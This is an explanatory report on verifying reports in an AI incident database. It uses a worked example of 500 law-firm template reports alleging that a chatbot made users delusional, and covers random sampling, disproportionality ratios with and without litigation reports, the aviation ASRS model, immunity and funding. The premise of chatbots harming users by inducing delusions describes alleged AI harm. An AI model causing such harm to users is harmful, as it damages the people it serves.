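Grading introduces a bias because lawyers routinely collect records, so their clients will often get better grades than people with the same injury and no lawyer. Users who look only at grades A and B may therefore see a larger share of litigation-related reports than the whole database contains. Someone could also forge a transcript to get a B, which is one reason to verify a sample.

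### Five hundred near-identical reports

Suppose a law firm posts a template on its website for people who believe a chatbot made a relative delusional. Within a month, the database receives 500 near-identical reports about chatbot X.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Reachable reporter | 460 reporters reply and 40 do not |
| Legal claim | 325 of the 460 disclose a claim or a lawyer |
| Model, date and transcript | 290 supply all three |
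| Grouping | The 460 reports describe 400 events, all in one template group |
| Grading | 250 events get a B, 110 a C and 40 a D |
| Random sample | Staff check 60 of the 250 B events, and none fails |
| Publication | 500 raw reports, 400 distinct events and 60 verified incidents |

To pass, an event must have a real reporter, a conversation that matches an independent record, and a medical or other record of the harm. All 60 sampled events pass and move up to grade A. The other 190 stay at grade B because nobody has checked them individually, but the sample gives evidence about them as a group.

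If 5% of the 250 events were false, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones would all pass is about 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 4.6%. To find the largest false share *p* that is reasonably consistent with a perfect result, statisticians often set that chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. If none of *n* randomly chosen items fails, we can be about 95% confident that the true share of failures is below 3/*n*. Here that is 3/60, or 5%, so probably no more than about 12 of the 250 events are false. One failure among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%. To lower the limit to 1% in a very large group, staff would have to check 300 events and find no failures.

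The result applies only to the group that staff sampled, not to the 150 events with a C or D, many of which may be true but impossible to check. The sample also has to come from the template group itself. If template events made up a tenth of the database, a sample of 60 from the whole database would include only about six of them. Even if all six passed, almost 40% of the template events could still be false.

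A computer should choose the sample at random after the reports arrive. If the law firm could choose, it would send its best cases, and if staff checked only the reports that looked suspicious, they could not estimate what share of the rest were false. Random selection is fair to honest reporters, but it burdens the 60 people selected, who have to find records and answer questions about a painful event.

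Some checks will remain unresolved. A reporter may stop answering, or the developer may refuse to search its logs because a match would help the other side in a lawsuit. Suppose 48 events pass, none fails and 12 are unresolved. Leaving out the 12 gives an upper limit of 3/48, or about 6%, on the false share, but only if the unresolved events are as reliable as the others. If all 12 were false, the false share would be 20% in the sample and could plausibly be as high as 30% in the whole group. The database should publish the numbers of passed, failed and unresolved events, because otherwise people could evade the check by not answering.

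Even a perfect result would show only that the events happened, not that chatbot X caused the delusions.

### Results with and without litigation-related reports

Suppose the database already had 1,000 distinct reports about chatbot X, 100 of which concerned delusions. All other chatbots together have 10,000 reports, of which 200, or 2%, concern delusions. Among the 400 new events, at least one reporter disclosed a legal claim for 280. The PRR for chatbot X and delusions then depends on which reports an analyst counts:

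| Reports counted for chatbot X | About delusions | All | Share | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything received, with duplicates | 600 | 1,500 | 40.0% | 20.0 |
| All distinct events with a reachable reporter | 500 | 1,400 | 35.7% | 17.9 |
| Without the 280 disclosed claims | 220 | 1,120 | 19.6% | 9.8 |
| Without the whole template group | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 5.0 |

The PRR of 17.9 is too high for a fair comparison because the law firm recruited reports about chatbot X and nobody did the same for competing chatbots. But the PRR of 5.0 leaves out people who would have reported without the firm's help. If there were 40 of them, adding them back would give 140 reports about delusions out of 1,040, and a PRR of 6.7. Analysts can't tell from the reports how many such people there were or which reports are theirs.

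The true value could also lie outside the range from 5.0 to 17.9. News coverage may have prompted many of the original 100 reports, and removing lawyers' reports does not correct for that. A PRR that stays high without lawyers' reports does not prove harm, as the isotretinoin case showed.

People without lawyers may also complain elsewhere. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% to a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, a public database will miss most ordinary complaints but receive many of those that law firms encourage. Neither the number of lawyers' reports nor the number of other reports would then be a good guide to how many people had been harmed.

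The database should therefore publish its figures with and without flagged reports, as Muñoz and Dal Pan did for FAERS. In this example, the signal is well above the usual threshold of 2 either way, which is a good reason to investigate. If it had disappeared without the template group, the next step would be to look at the 60 verified cases for something distinctive, such as a change in behavior after a particular update. Neither result would give the risk to a user, because that requires usage figures, which checking reports cannot supply. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of these figures as an unresolved problem for AI reporting.

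Separate files for raw reports and verified incidents would make it harder to present 500 accusations as 500 established harms, as people did with death reports in VAERS. But people could still quote the raw total, and if 60 of the 500 had been verified, a company could present those as the only incidents. Every chart of raw reports should therefore have "unverified" in its title, so that screenshots include it, and every row of the data should show the report's grade and litigation label.

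Publishing reports can also affect later ones. Dai and colleagues ask whether people who see that others have reported a problem become more likely to report it themselves. A live count of reports would show a law firm how well its campaign was working. Releasing the raw file once a month, after staff have grouped the reports, would reduce this effect and still let outside researchers check the staff's decisions. Urgent safety warnings should not wait for the monthly release.

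### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles unverified reports differently. It grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974. According to NASA slides (2021), pilots had reported a safety problem to their company, but there was no way to share it with other airlines. The system opened in April 1976, and NASA says it has since collected more than 2 million reports of unsafe events, near misses and hazards.

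The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognized that pilots would not trust a program run by the agency that could punish them.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) allows anyone to report, but about 78% of reports come from flight crews, according to slides by NASA (2021). Two expert analysts read every report within three to five days. The staff combine reports of the same event, remove the names of people and airlines and flight details that could identify them, and add the result to a public database.

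Staff also contact some reporters for more information, but they cannot contact them all. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that the staff of about ten part-time experts fully processed only 20% of reports. Full processing meant contacting the reporter, writing a summary and posting it in the database. The workload has grown since. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* gave a projection of more than 100,000 reports and 243 safety alerts for 2023, or about one alert for every 400 reports.

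Reporters get limited immunity in return. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can avoid the FAA's penalty by reporting it to ASRS within ten days, provided the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years (NASA gives the full conditions). The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it can still find that the pilot broke the rule, according to the law firm Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*.

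These incentives are almost the reverse of a claimant's. A pilot who uses the immunity admits a mistake and would gain nothing by exaggerating it, whereas a claimant blames someone else's product and may receive money if others agree. ASRS therefore has less reason to ask about lawyers, and its success is weak evidence that an AI database could omit the question.

### What carries over to AI

Removing names, calling reporters back, and having a neutral operator would all work for an AI incident database. The operator should not be a developer, a law firm, or an advocacy group that refers people to lawyers, because each would have a conflict of interest. Removing all identifying details would cause a problem because lawsuits last for years and staff must be able to recognize the same person in a later report. Staff could keep the names in a separate, restricted file and publish only a case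 number.

Immunity would help with a different group of reporters, those who may stay silent for fear of punishment, such as an engineer who saw a chatbot harm users or a hospital that relied on its bad advice. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could obtain the reports for use in court. But the protection should not extend to the underlying facts, or companies could report a harm to hide it from the people they had injured. Immunity from penalties would not change claimants' incentives, because they have no violation to confess.

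Recording the delay between an incident and its report would be better than enforcing a deadline. A ten-day limit would exclude many old cases that a lawsuit had prompted people to report, but it would also exclude reports from families, who may need months to understand what happened in a relative's conversations.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines have. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS, only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left. AI developers compete fiercely and share little technical information, and their products cause harm in many industries. Wei and Heim also argue that learning from mistakes and holding companies responsible are goals that need different designs, and that pursuing both may require separate systems. For AI, that could mean a confidential channel for employees and companies alongside a public one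 for everyone else. Most litigation-related reports would go to the public channel, where staff would apply the seven steps.

### Who would pay

Sampling reduces the cost of verification. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a database receives 10,000 reports a year, that basic intake takes 15 minutes per report, and that full verification takes three hours. Intake would take 2,500 hours. Verifying 20 samples of 60 reports each would add 3,600 hours, bringing the total to 6,100, or about three and a half full-time jobs. Verifying every report would bring the total to 32,500 hours, or about 19 jobs. At $120,000 per job, sampling would cost roughly $420,000 a year and verifying every report roughly $2.2 million, excluding software, security and legal advice.

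The smaller sum is modest for a government but large for a charity. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that reporting systems need not require massive new spending or new agencies. But Dixon and Frase found in 2024 that the main AI incident databases depended on volunteers and private donations. Dai and colleagues warn that independent projects often close when their funding ends, as happened to a browser extension that checked Uber drivers' pay.

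Publicly funding the database would follow the aviation model, in which the FAA funds most of the work and NASA pays for the program's director, according to NASA slides (2013). But public funding does not guarantee enough staff. Connell told InvestigateWest that the aviation program's funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept reaching new highs.

Charging law firms for bulk reports would make them pay for the work they create, but it would also give them a reason to hide their involvement, which is the information the database most needs. A fee on developers would be more practical if the law set the amount and an independent body collected it, so that no company could cut the budget after an embarrassing finding. If the fee depended on the number of users, developers would also have to disclose that number, which the database could use to calculate incident rates.
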